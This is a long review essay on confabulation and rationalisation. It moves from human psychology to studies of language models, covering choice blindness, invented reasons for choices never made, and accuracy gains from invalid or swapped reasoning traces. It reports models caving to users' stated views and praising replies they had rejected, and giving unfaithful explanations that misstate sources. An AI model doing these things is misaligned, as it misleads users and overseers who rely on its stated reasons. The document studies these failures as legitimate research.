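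People can also make worse judgments and choices when they give their reasons first. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that a consumer magazine's experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was only 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and other colleagues reported in 1993 that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

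Wilson proposes that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adopt the preference those reasons support, even if other qualities had mattered more to them. Because the list shapes the preference, it resembles a chain of thought more than a post-hoc explanation. The jam tasters might have passed a test of whether their answers depended on their reasoning, even though that reasoning made their answers worse.

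### Cushman's case for rationalisation

These results make it puzzling that people invent reasons, and even more puzzling that they believe them. Rationalisation means constructing reasons that would justify something one has already done. Cushman argues that it is useful on average because it moves information from one part of the mind to another.

He starts from two ways behaviour can come about. In planning, a person works out which action would best satisfy their desires, given their beliefs. Instincts, habits and social norms prompt an action more directly. An infant who pulls back from an edge does so by instinct, without first believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid a fall.

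Such influences tend to be good guides, because natural selection, past rewards and cultural evolution have shaped them. They carry information about the world, but only as prompts to act, and planning needs beliefs and desires. Rationalisation supplies these. The person treats the act as if they had planned it, infers the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and adopts them. The infant, for example, concludes that heights are dangerous. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because the belief is not why the infant pulled back, but it is true and the child can now use it in planning.

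A person could, of course, infer nonsense. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman's answer is that the inference roughly follows Bayes' rule, which in this case can be written as

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with the belief would act this way, and the second is how credible the belief was before the action. "Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would both explain the recoil, but other knowledge about animals rules out the crossbows. Cushman also predicts that people will learn nothing from an obvious misfire, such as jumping away from a rubber snake.

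Habits are harder to fit into this account, because the experience that trained a habit should also have taught the person the corresponding belief. Cushman suggests that people may forget the experience but keep the habit, or may never have paid attention to the lesson. Habits can also reveal useful intermediate goals. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may explain that she wanted to catch her opponent off balance, and can then plan with that goal in mind.

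Cushman's example of a norm comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafood. Most of it is toxic, but he says most mothers avoid it simply because of the taboo. A mother who rationalised her own avoidance could conclude that the fish are dangerous, then work out that she should not feed them to her baby or to sick people. Dahl and Waltzer object that most of the mothers in the original interviews said the foods were risky. This weakens the example less than they suppose, because rationalisation would produce the same belief, and we cannot tell from the interviews whether the belief came before or after the habit.

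The argument depends on the act being good. If the act came from prejudice or an experimenter's trick, the same process will produce a false belief. Strandberg's participants changed their political views to fit answers they had never given.

### Self-serving reasons

Many of the published replies say that Cushman omits ordinary rationalisation. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine a customer, Dana, who receives $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that the cashier is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, and keeps the money, though she would have condemned anyone else for doing so. Self-interest led her to the conclusion and then biased her search for reasons, none of which mentions it. Arguing with her is frustrating because she can replace each refuted reason with another.

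Jake Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. He thinks rationalisation keeps people motivated by protecting their belief that they are good and competent. Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann cite a study of hiring in which people who rationalised their decisions discriminated more by gender, yet considered themselves more objective. Such explanations are worse than no explanation if the aim is to find and correct a bias.

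A false reason can do harm even without a selfish motive. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg describe a worker who saves little for retirement because older colleagues do the same, but who gives a different reason for the decision. The older colleagues have a more generous pension, so copying them is a mistake. The mistake would have been easier to spot if the worker had known that the colleagues' example was the real cause.

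In his response, Cushman accepts the distinction. He separates "self-serving" rationalisation, which generally makes reasoning worse, from the "self-benefitting" kind he means, and admits that "Self-Reflection Is Useful" might have been a better title. He leaves open whether the same mental process produces both kinds.

There is little evidence for the beneficial kind of rationalisation. The best example in the exchange comes from Wim De Neys, in whose experiments people must answer a reasoning problem at once and then get time to think. People who solve it often get it right the first time but cannot say why until they have deliberated. The justification they construct is good, and other people can use it to check the answer. But the experiments don't show that constructing it improved anyone's later reasoning, as Cushman's theory requires. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle propose testing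 this by training people to rationalise more, or preventing them from doing so, and seeing whether their plans get better or worse.

### Predictability, reputation and self-image

Other commentators agree that rationalisation is useful but think the benefit is social. In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) argue that rationalising makes people easier to cooperate with, by making their motives more coherent and their actions easier to predict.

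They offer two objections to Cushman's account. In the first, someone walks the dog by the road instead of the river, partly on impulse, and explains the choice as fear of the river path. The explanation adds a fear but leaves the impulse in place, so the next day the person avoids the river more strongly than the fear alone would explain. The person then infers a greater fear, and eventually becomes terrified of the path. This would happen only if the person counted the same impulse as new evidence each day. A careful reasoner would not do that, but nobody has shown that people are careful about this.

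Stanford and colleagues' second objection is empirical. They had found that people judge a child left alone to be in more danger if the parent has gone to meet a lover than if the parent has gone to work, even when the circumstances are otherwise identical. The finding shows that people can make their beliefs more coherent but less accurate by adjusting a factual belief to fit a moral judgement. It does not show that coherence makes people easier to predict, which Stanford and colleagues infer.

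Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that a stated reason might predict future behaviour even if it was false when the person gave it, because giving a reason commits the speaker. The speaker signals to listeners that they share certain values and will keep following them, and loses reputation if they don't. Altay and Mercier support this with findings that people rationalise less when their actions are private. In another study they cite, asking people to justify a choice made those in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and those in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. They also say that only humans rationalise, which would suit a social explanation. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones report contrary evidence that capuchin monkeys come to like a treat less after rejecting it.

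According to the philosopher Neil Levy, the main benefit is that other people can use the speaker's explanation. They can coordinate with the speaker, decide which parts of the behaviour to copy, and criticise the stated reasons. Those reasons don't have to be the real ones for criticism to be useful, as long as the speaker will respond to it.

In *Stranger than Fiction* (2018), Lisa Bortolotti weighs the harms and benefits of everyday confabulation. She argues that a shopper who confabulates may know which stockings she likes, but her explanation is ill-grounded and tends to lead to further ill-grounded beliefs, for example about the quality of the brand. However, a confabulator usually has no access to the true explanation, so the realistic alternative is to say "I don't know". Compared with that, confabulating helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. Bortolotti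 thinks a better-grounded explanation could not do this as easily, and "because they were on the right" would probably do little for anyone's sense of competence.

Comparing a confabulated explanation with silence is fair to the confabulator, who cannot give a better one, but less clearly fair to a listener, who might prefer "I don't know" to a reason that leads them to look for the cause in the wrong place.

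### Choice blindness in preference labelling

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Wu tested whether people who make these judgements are subject to choice blindness. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of replies. After 10 of the comparisons, they had to justify their choice. The page showed them the reply they had selected in six of these cases and the other reply, labelled as their choice, in four.

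Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one that mentioned Venus, then praised the other, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure probably overstates how many people failed to notice the swap. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected, and people doing paid work online may not bother to do that. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the displayed one, which suggests that those participants remembered what they had chosen. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

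Wu argues that this threatens the training data, and shows that flipping a share of the labels can badly weaken the training signal while a standard accuracy score barely changes. The link between the two experiments is weak, because the swaps took place after the participants had chosen, so their recorded choices would still have been correct. The swap experiment does cast doubt on the written justifications, which would mislead a developer who used them to find out what people want from a model.

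### Choice blindness in models

Wu gave a similar test to 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies. For each pair, it chose one reply and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine of the models went along with the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had called the first reply unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this reply, the model praised it as focused and clear, and criticised the one it had actually chosen.

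Most of the models therefore look far less blind than people, but they had the advantage that their original answer was still in the text they were processing, whereas the human participants had to remember theirs. A fairer comparison would let people keep a written note of each choice.

Wu also ran a version in which the models had stated only their choice, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, the basis for the paper's headline claim that blindness surges to "over 50%". Six models still detected almost every false statement, and one became better at it. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch only by matching it against their earlier text. However, the models could still compare the switch with their stated choice. DeepSeek-R1 may have deferred to the experimenter because it had given no reasons that would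 make it resist.

Models deferred much more when the experimenter expressed an opinion. In a third version, the experimenter said, without misreporting the choice, that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this version ran correctly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Changing one's mind is not always a mistake, particularly when choosing between two mediocre replies, but a model that gives in this easily will produce reasons for whichever side the user favours.

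### The secret choice

In the human experiments, people had made a real choice before they misdescribed it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a case in which there was no earlier choice to describe. Shkolnikov gave ten numbered options to two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and told each to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He later asked each model which option it had chosen.

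The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so the model's internal state, which depends only on that text, must have been the same too. When Shkolnikov then asked, the answers were spread across the ten options. Those differences cannot have existed at the time of the supposed choice. The model might have leaned towards some options in general, but it had not secretly chosen one for that particular game.

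He then compared this with games where a choice did exist. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he let a model pick an option at random and added the pick to the conversation, the model's later answers matched that pick in about 99% of cases. So the models can stay consistent with a choice once it is in the text.

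When asked to explain a choice that the conversation attributed to them, the models likewise gave reasons for whichever option it was. In a control, the prompt said that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered, and the model repeated this reason. Shkolnikov treats the control as a case in which the reason existed beforehand. It did exist in the text, but the experimenter had written both the choice and the reason, so the reason had not caused the choice.

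The test shows that a fluent reason is no evidence of an earlier decision, but it doesn't rule out that models sometimes have reasons for their choices. The models in these games could not write anything before replying "DONE". A model that first wrote down an option in private reasoning, and could still read it later, would have a real choice to report.

### Which human benefits a model could share

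The benefit Cushman describes requires memory, because the invented belief has to last long enough to inform later decisions. A model has something like memory within a conversation, because its explanation becomes part of the text it uses to compute its next answer. After the conversation ends, the explanation has no further effect unless someone stores it where the model will read it again or trains a model on it.

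It also requires the original behaviour to be worth learning from, which it often will be. Training shaped Claude's shortcut for 36 + 59 to give correct sums, much as selection shaped the infant's fear of heights. Claude's explanation that it carried the one misdescribes the shortcut, but carrying is a sound method that a model could use for a longer sum. If an answer came from a planted hint, however, the model would draw a false belief from explaining it and might then build on that belief.

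Altay and Mercier attribute predictability to commitment and social accountability. People keep to their stated reasons partly because others will hold it against them if they don't, so a colleague's explanation of one decision gives some assurance about the next. A model has no reputation at stake in the conversation. Its consistency comes from the conversation's earlier text, which a new conversation doesn't include, and Wu found that one expression of disagreement was usually enough to overturn that consistency. A model's explanation may still help a reader predict its next answer, but researchers have to establish this by testing the model, because there is no social reason to expect it.

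Bortolotti and Quilty-Dunn both describe benefits to the self-image and motivation of the person who confabulates. None of these experiments gives any reason to think that a model works better when it has a flattering account of itself. Even if it did, the reader of the explanation would not benefit directly.

Levy's suggestion that stating reasons lets others criticise them applies best to language models, because it requires only a listener who can judge the reasons and a speaker who can respond. A model can respond within the conversation, but it may do as Dana does and find a new reason for the same answer, or it may simply defer to the user. A user can check for both problems by offering a good objection in one conversation and a bad one in another, and seeing whether only the good one changes the answer.

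## Prompting and training experiments where wrong explanations still help

Explanations also often help models answer more accurately when developers include them in training data or in the worked examples in a prompt. In many experiments, this gain hardly depends on whether the explanations are correct.

There are four main accounts of where the gain comes from, and more than one can be true. Each can be tested by altering the text in a different way.

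| Account | How to test it | Result if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation: more text gives the model more processing before it answers | Replace the explanation with meaningless filler | The gain remains |
| Format: the text shows the model what kind of output to write | Keep the layout and style but make the reasoning invalid | The gain remains |
| Relevant content: certain words link the question to the answer | Shuffle the words, or exchange explanations between questions | The gain survives shuffling but not exchange |
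| Real inference: each step supplies a result that the next one needs | Break the steps, and test on problems too long to solve without them | The gain disappears on long problems |

The extra computation from filler tokens improves accuracy modestly. In a test from *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them without writing any reasoning. Fifty dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also reports gains from filler in models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with larger gains in smaller models.

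When a solution ends by stating an answer, that line can affect a model's output more than the reasoning before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models ready-made solutions and varied the reasoning and the final answer line separately. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 98.7% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the last line was correct, and 35.3% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong. Tests that measure faithfulness by corrupting the reasoning can therefore mislead if they leave the answer line in place.

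### Invalid worked examples

In 2022, people usually got a model to reason step by step by starting the prompt with a few solved problems. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that models still did surprisingly well when the reasoning in those examples was invalid. They did much worse when the steps were incoherent or irrelevant to the question.

Critics objected that such tests used only a few easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) used 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, three worked examples per task. In one version, they kept the correct answers but made the reasoning invalid. For example, the reasoning for one date problem was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Averaged over all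 the tasks, valid reasoning gave the best results, invalid reasoning did almost as well, and examples with answers alone did worst. While preparing the test, the researchers also found errors in the published examples for three of the tasks. One example changed −41 to −61 partway through and gave −61 × −3 as 123.

Schaeffer and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that "completely illogical reasoning" in the prompt does no significant harm. Their invalid examples kept much that was right, including the rules of the task and the general layout of a solution. More importantly, only the examples contained the invalid reasoning, and Codex still wrote its own reasoning for each new question. In the 2022 experiments, models wrote much the same reasoning after invalid examples as after valid ones. The examples probably showed the model what kind of text to write, and the model supplied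 the logic. This supports the format account, but it doesn't show that a model can reach right answers through invalid steps of its own.

Worked examples have less effect on newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that adding noise to the examples given to three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models barely changed their accuracy on mathematics problems in most settings. The largest model sometimes did slightly better with the noise. The paper suggests that these models ignore the examples and reason as they would without them.

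### Explanations borrowed from another model

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, improved the answers of large models with explanations of a much smaller one. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

1. Choose a small model that is cheap to analyse, such as GPT-2.
2. Find questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the small model is most confidently wrong.
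3. Calculate which words in each question contribute most to the small model's score for the correct answer, and keep the top five.
4. Put these questions in the large model's prompt, each with its correct answer and a sentence that names the five words as important clues.

With this prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.7% over seven tasks, compared with 60.8% when the examples had only answers and 62.9% when they included human-written reasoning. The sentences about clues cannot be faithful explanations of GPT-3.5, because they describe a different model.

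However, most of the gain seems to come from the choice of examples. When Krishna and colleagues chose examples at random and explained them the same way, the average was only 62.0%. Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations gave 69.7%, still less than choosing the small model's most confident mistakes. The main experiments don't include the most direct test of the explanations, which would be to use the same difficult examples without the clue words.

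Some of the test sets also appear to be very small. On a sarcasm-recognition task, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.0% to 91.6%, one of its three largest improvements over answers alone. All the scores on this task are consistent with a test of 36 questions, in which case the improvement would be six more correct answers.

### Training on reasons written backwards

A model can retain the benefit of an invented explanation if someone trains it on that explanation. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only a few examples of written reasoning:

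1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, they tell it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They call this rationalisation.
4. They delete the hint from the prompt, so that the model appears to have reached the answer unaided.
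5. They train the original model on both sets of reasoning, then repeat the process with the newly trained model until accuracy stops improving.

One sample question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The explanation given the hint "grocery cart" is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense.

The first step samples the reasoning *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), where *x* is the question, and rationalisation samples it from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), where *y* is the correct answer. On a hard question, the model may be much more likely to produce good reasoning when it is given the correct answer.

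Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On five-option commonsense questions, it scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without rationalisation, and 72.5% after STaR with rationalisation. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%, so rationalisation added only 0.6 percentage points. Rationalisation helped most at the start of training on addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

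Rationalisation also added questions to the training set. On the commonsense task, it raised the share of questions the researchers could use from 69.7% to 86.7%, and the added questions were ones the model had answered incorrectly. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the last 3.7 points came from the explanations and how much from practice on harder questions.

The quality of the reasoning still mattered. When the researchers made the model's output more random to collect more data, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and training on these made the model worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. STaR filters out much bad reasoning by checking the final answer, but some gets through, especially on multiple-choice questions. The model often asserted that the chosen option had the required property without saying why.

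STaR deletes the hint, so the text it produces would fail a hint test for faithfulness. A developer who uses STaR to improve accuracy should test separately whether the trained model discloses hints less often.

### What the words contribute

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested word order and the position of explanations in training data. They had a larger model explain the correct answers to a set of questions, then trained small models on the answers and explanations. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on commonsense questions. When trained without explanations, it scored 63.1%.

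| Explanation in the training data | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Words shuffled | 34.6% | 69.6% |

Explanations after the answer worked better, even though a model trained this way answers first and can stop there. The explanation therefore can't have helped it reason at test time or given it extra computation before the answer. The result for shuffled words shows that the gain didn't require coherent reasoning either. Shuffling did great harm when the explanation came first, probably because the model had to produce jumbled words before answering.

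The gain depended on particular words. When Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the words that most influenced the answer, accuracy was 71.3%, and shuffling those words made almost no difference. When they randomly masked most of the words, the gain disappeared. Training GPT-2 to produce meaningless filler before the answer helped up to a point, but never as much as an explanation. For these small models and short questions, the relevant-content account fits best.

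A model can score higher while relying more on misleading cues. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) investigates this problem. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, the word "nobody" often accompanies a contradiction, so a model can score well by noticing such words without understanding the sentences. Ross and colleagues trained six small models to give an answer and then an explanation, using explanations written by people, and tested them on questions where the cues pointed to the wrong answer.

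The explanations helped mainly when there was little training data. With 1,000 training examples, they raised the BART-large model's accuracy on the misleading questions by 2.0 percentage points. When the researchers swapped explanations between questions, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, although the text was still fluent and on a similar subject. With larger training sets, explanations made several models rely more on the cues. Training such a model to explain itself could therefore make it less trustworthy even though it appears more reliable.

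The kind of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, explaining why the correct answer was right improved accuracy by 2.2 points, but explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the explanations of wrong options to the same maximum length as the others didn't remove the harm.

Larger models within the same family generally benefited more. Ross and colleagues connect this with Lampinen and colleagues' (2022) finding that explanations in prompts improved accuracy only in larger models.

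### Reasoning from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* and trained models on reasoning about a different problem from the one they had to solve. The models had to find a route through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded each square the algorithm considered and that square's estimated distance from the goal. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program could check every step a model wrote.

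The researchers trained some models on mazes with the correct records, others on the same mazes and routes with the records swapped between mazes, and others on routes alone. They trained most of these models from scratch, but in an appendix they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. The figures are the percentage of mazes solved.

| Model and test mazes | Routes alone | Correct records | Swapped records |
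|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, mazes with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped records did as well as those trained on correct records, and far better than those trained without records. Accuracy fell when correct and swapped records were mixed, but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent text matters more than correct text.

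They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with these findings, which is misleading. Swapped records look useful there only when compared with the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of the mazes. The model did slightly worse with swapped records than when trained on routes alone, while correct records gave it a clear advantage over routes alone in mazes with long corridors. The famous result may depend on starting with a model that can learn very little from the answers alone. This would also explain why swapped explanations didn't help BART-large, which already knew English.

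*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on arithmetic word problems with known dependencies between quantities. Small models trained from scratch on swapped reasoning solved 82% of problems in the range of lengths they had trained on, compared with 100% for models trained on correct reasoning. But they did well mainly on short problems. With 15 operations, the longest in training, they solved 20%, compared with 99%. With 20 operations, they solved 16.5%, compared with 83.3%, and a model that always answered "zero" would get about 15%. These results are the best evidence here for the real-inference account, because they suggest that a model can solve a short problem internally while writing nonsense but needs written steps that belong to the problem when it is long.

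Lightly scrambled reasoning did as well as correct reasoning, even on the long problems, although none of it passed the automatic check. One garbled step is enough to fail the check, so the reasoning failed even though most of the text was intact. Heavier scrambling seriously hurt performance.

Two other papers studied reasoning that models had written themselves. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They then trained Qwen and Llama models on either the attempts with right final answers or those with wrong ones. Training only on the attempts with wrong answers kept 94.7% of the gain on mathematical tests. It also improved accuracy on the training problems, even though the training text had answered them incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the models mainly learned habits such as breaking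 a problem into parts and keeping a long argument going, using knowledge they already had.

A long solution can fail because of one slip, so much of the reasoning in a failed attempt may be valid. Separating the effects of bad reasoning from those of bad answers requires varying the two independently. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) does this by using some training examples that combine correct reasoning with a wrong answer and others that combine wrong reasoning with a correct answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written reasoning with wrong answers sometimes worked better than training on correct reasoning written by people. The proposed explanation is that a model learns more easily from text resembling what it would write itself.

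### Gains for the model and information for the reader

A gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the text informs a reader. The models trained on swapped records solved most of their mazes while writing about other mazes. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and reasoning text, which is the English meaning a person reads in those tokens. The tokens can help the model reach an answer even if the English is misleading.

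Training for accuracy can also make the text less informative. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct records from mazes with open, looping passages, then trained it further by rewarding correct routes. Its accuracy on mazes of that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid reasoning fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Invalid reasoning is also not always easy to spot. Puduppully and colleagues found that a model trained only on valid reasoning still gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. More than half of these solutions had no errors of arithmetic or form but used the wrong quantities.

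### Flawed explanations as a warning sign

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) found that explanations can be informative about an answer even when they do little to improve it. They tested four models on three tasks, with explanations before or after the answers. Three of the models gained little, and explaining before answering sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 56.8% to 41.8%. Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, improved clearly on all three tasks.

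They then checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning that it agreed with the given passage, and whether it was consistent, meaning that it supported the model's answer. One task used short artificial passages, so a program could check the explanations. A passage might state, among other things, that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question would be who hangs out with a student.

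When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations on this task were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. It usually gave reasons that would have justified its answer, and made up a fact if necessary. No true pair of statements in the passage supports a wrong answer, so an explanation that supports one has to misreport the passage. In 89.6% of cases, the answer was correct and the explanation factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation was not factual. Checking an explanation against the passage can therefore help show whether the answer is correct, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

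To correct InstructGPT's answers, Ye and Durrett went through its five most probable ones in order and accepted the first whose explanation did not contradict the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Natural text is harder to check automatically, so for a question-answering task they estimated factuality from shared words. For each sentence *E* of the explanation, they found the paragraph *P* with the greatest overlap, and they scored the whole explanation by its worst sentence:

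*v* = min over *E* of [max over *P* of |*E* ∩ *P*| / |*E*|]

They then combined this score with the model's own probabilities *p* for the possible answers:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(*W*[*p*; *v*] + *b*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The weights *W* and *b* are learned from a small set of questions with known answers. This is a form of calibration, adjusting a model's confidence to match how often it is right. For question answering, it made the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were correct.

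The sentence task used a simpler version of the overlap score. With 128 labelled examples, adjusting InstructGPT's probabilities raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.4% without the explanation score and to 68.5% with it. The three-point difference between the two adjusted versions is a fairer measure of what the explanations contributed than the full improvement over the unadjusted model. With only 32 examples, the score didn't help.

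Word overlap between an explanation and its source passage is a weak test of whether the explanation is true. One explanation gave a figure of 64 for a manga series when the passage said 24. The 64 belonged to another series in the passage, and nearly all the explanation's other words matched the passage. The test also requires a trustworthy source, which a user who asks a model a general question may not have.

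Ye and Durrett warn that convincing explanations may deceive users into accepting wrong answers. On the artificial task, a reader who judged InstructGPT's answers only by whether its explanations supported them would have been right 57.2% of the time, barely more than the 54.8% from assuming that every answer was correct. Checking the explanations against the passage would have raised the reader's accuracy to 89.6%.

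## Tests of explanations as guides to fixing and steering a model

Developers can judge a model's explanation by acting on it. If the explanation for a failure is that the instructions were vague, a developer can make them more specific and run the task again. The explanation then serves as a hypothesis. A false one wastes little more than a run, provided the developer can tell whether the change helped without relying on the explanation.

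### Diagnosis inside a loop

Developers have automated this process. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model write reflections on the feedback from its attempts and stores them for later ones. Newer methods use such reflections to rewrite the prompt, so that a lesson applies to every new question. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that leaves the model's parameters alone and works as follows:

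1. Set aside some training questions for diagnosing failures and others for comparing prompts.
2. Pick a prompt to improve from among those with the best score so far on at least one comparison question.
3. Run it on a few diagnosis questions. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Show all of this to a language model, which attributes the successes and failures to parts of the prompt and writes a new version.
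5. Run the new prompt on the same questions. Discard it if the score has not improved. Otherwise keep it and score it on the comparison questions.
6. When the budget of runs is exhausted, return the prompt with the best average on the comparison questions.

In one task, GPT-4.1 Mini had to write a second search query after a first search answered only part of a question. GEPA replaced the original one-line prompt with instructions to search for the missing information instead of paraphrasing the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

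Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's parameters, raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO did better only on a set of competition mathematics problems, where it scored 38.0 and GEPA scored 32.0.

These scores don't show that the diagnoses were correct, and two other results in the paper suggest that much of the gain came from different sources. When the researchers changed step 2 so that the loop always worked on the top-scoring prompt, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. Prompts that GEPA wrote from Qwen3 8B's failures also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, and advice that helps a different model is probably more about the task than about why the first model failed.

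### What the diagnosis contributes

A more direct test is to give the loop false information. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts for expert science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, so the model was diagnosing errors it had not made. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task. Leaving out the answers lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles, and only when the loop adopted each new prompt without testing it.

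Their experiment could have missed modest effects, especially in the runs that tested each new prompt, since there were only five per condition. Their explanation is still plausible, because rewritten prompts mostly help with general matters, such as the format of the answer or not giving up too early, and a model can suggest those after almost any feedback. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found something similar when it compared a model's answers to 250 mathematics problems before and after GEPA. Eighteen answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The researchers' audit found no case where GEPA had corrected faulty reasoning, and the new prompt mainly made the final answer cleaner.

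Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the information given to the model when it rewrote the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. The last column below leaves out LiveBench-Math, one of their five question sets.

| What the rewriting model saw | Average accuracy | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no rewriting | 45.9 | 48.9 |
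| Failures, with five rewrites tried per round | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| No examples, with five rewrites tried per round | 50.4 | 51.4 |

A model that had seen none of its own mistakes achieved more than half of the gain by proposing rewrites for the loop to test. Seeing the failures helped greatly on LiveBench-Math, where accuracy was 67.7% with them and 46.3% without them. On the other four sets, it did not help on average. Each figure comes from a single run of the search, so small differences mean little.

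In other experiments, the diagnosis appeared to help more. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) reports that removing diagnostic feedback lowered results on four problems by 11% to 31%, more than removing any other component. In *Improving the Improver* (2026), the full method raised the score of a program for predicting patients' survival from 59.1 to 65.4, but the score rose only to 60.6 when the method could not analyse current errors. In *FLARE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repaired more code when it received a guess at the faulty line as well as a report of how the code had failed (54.9% against 50.3% on one test set).

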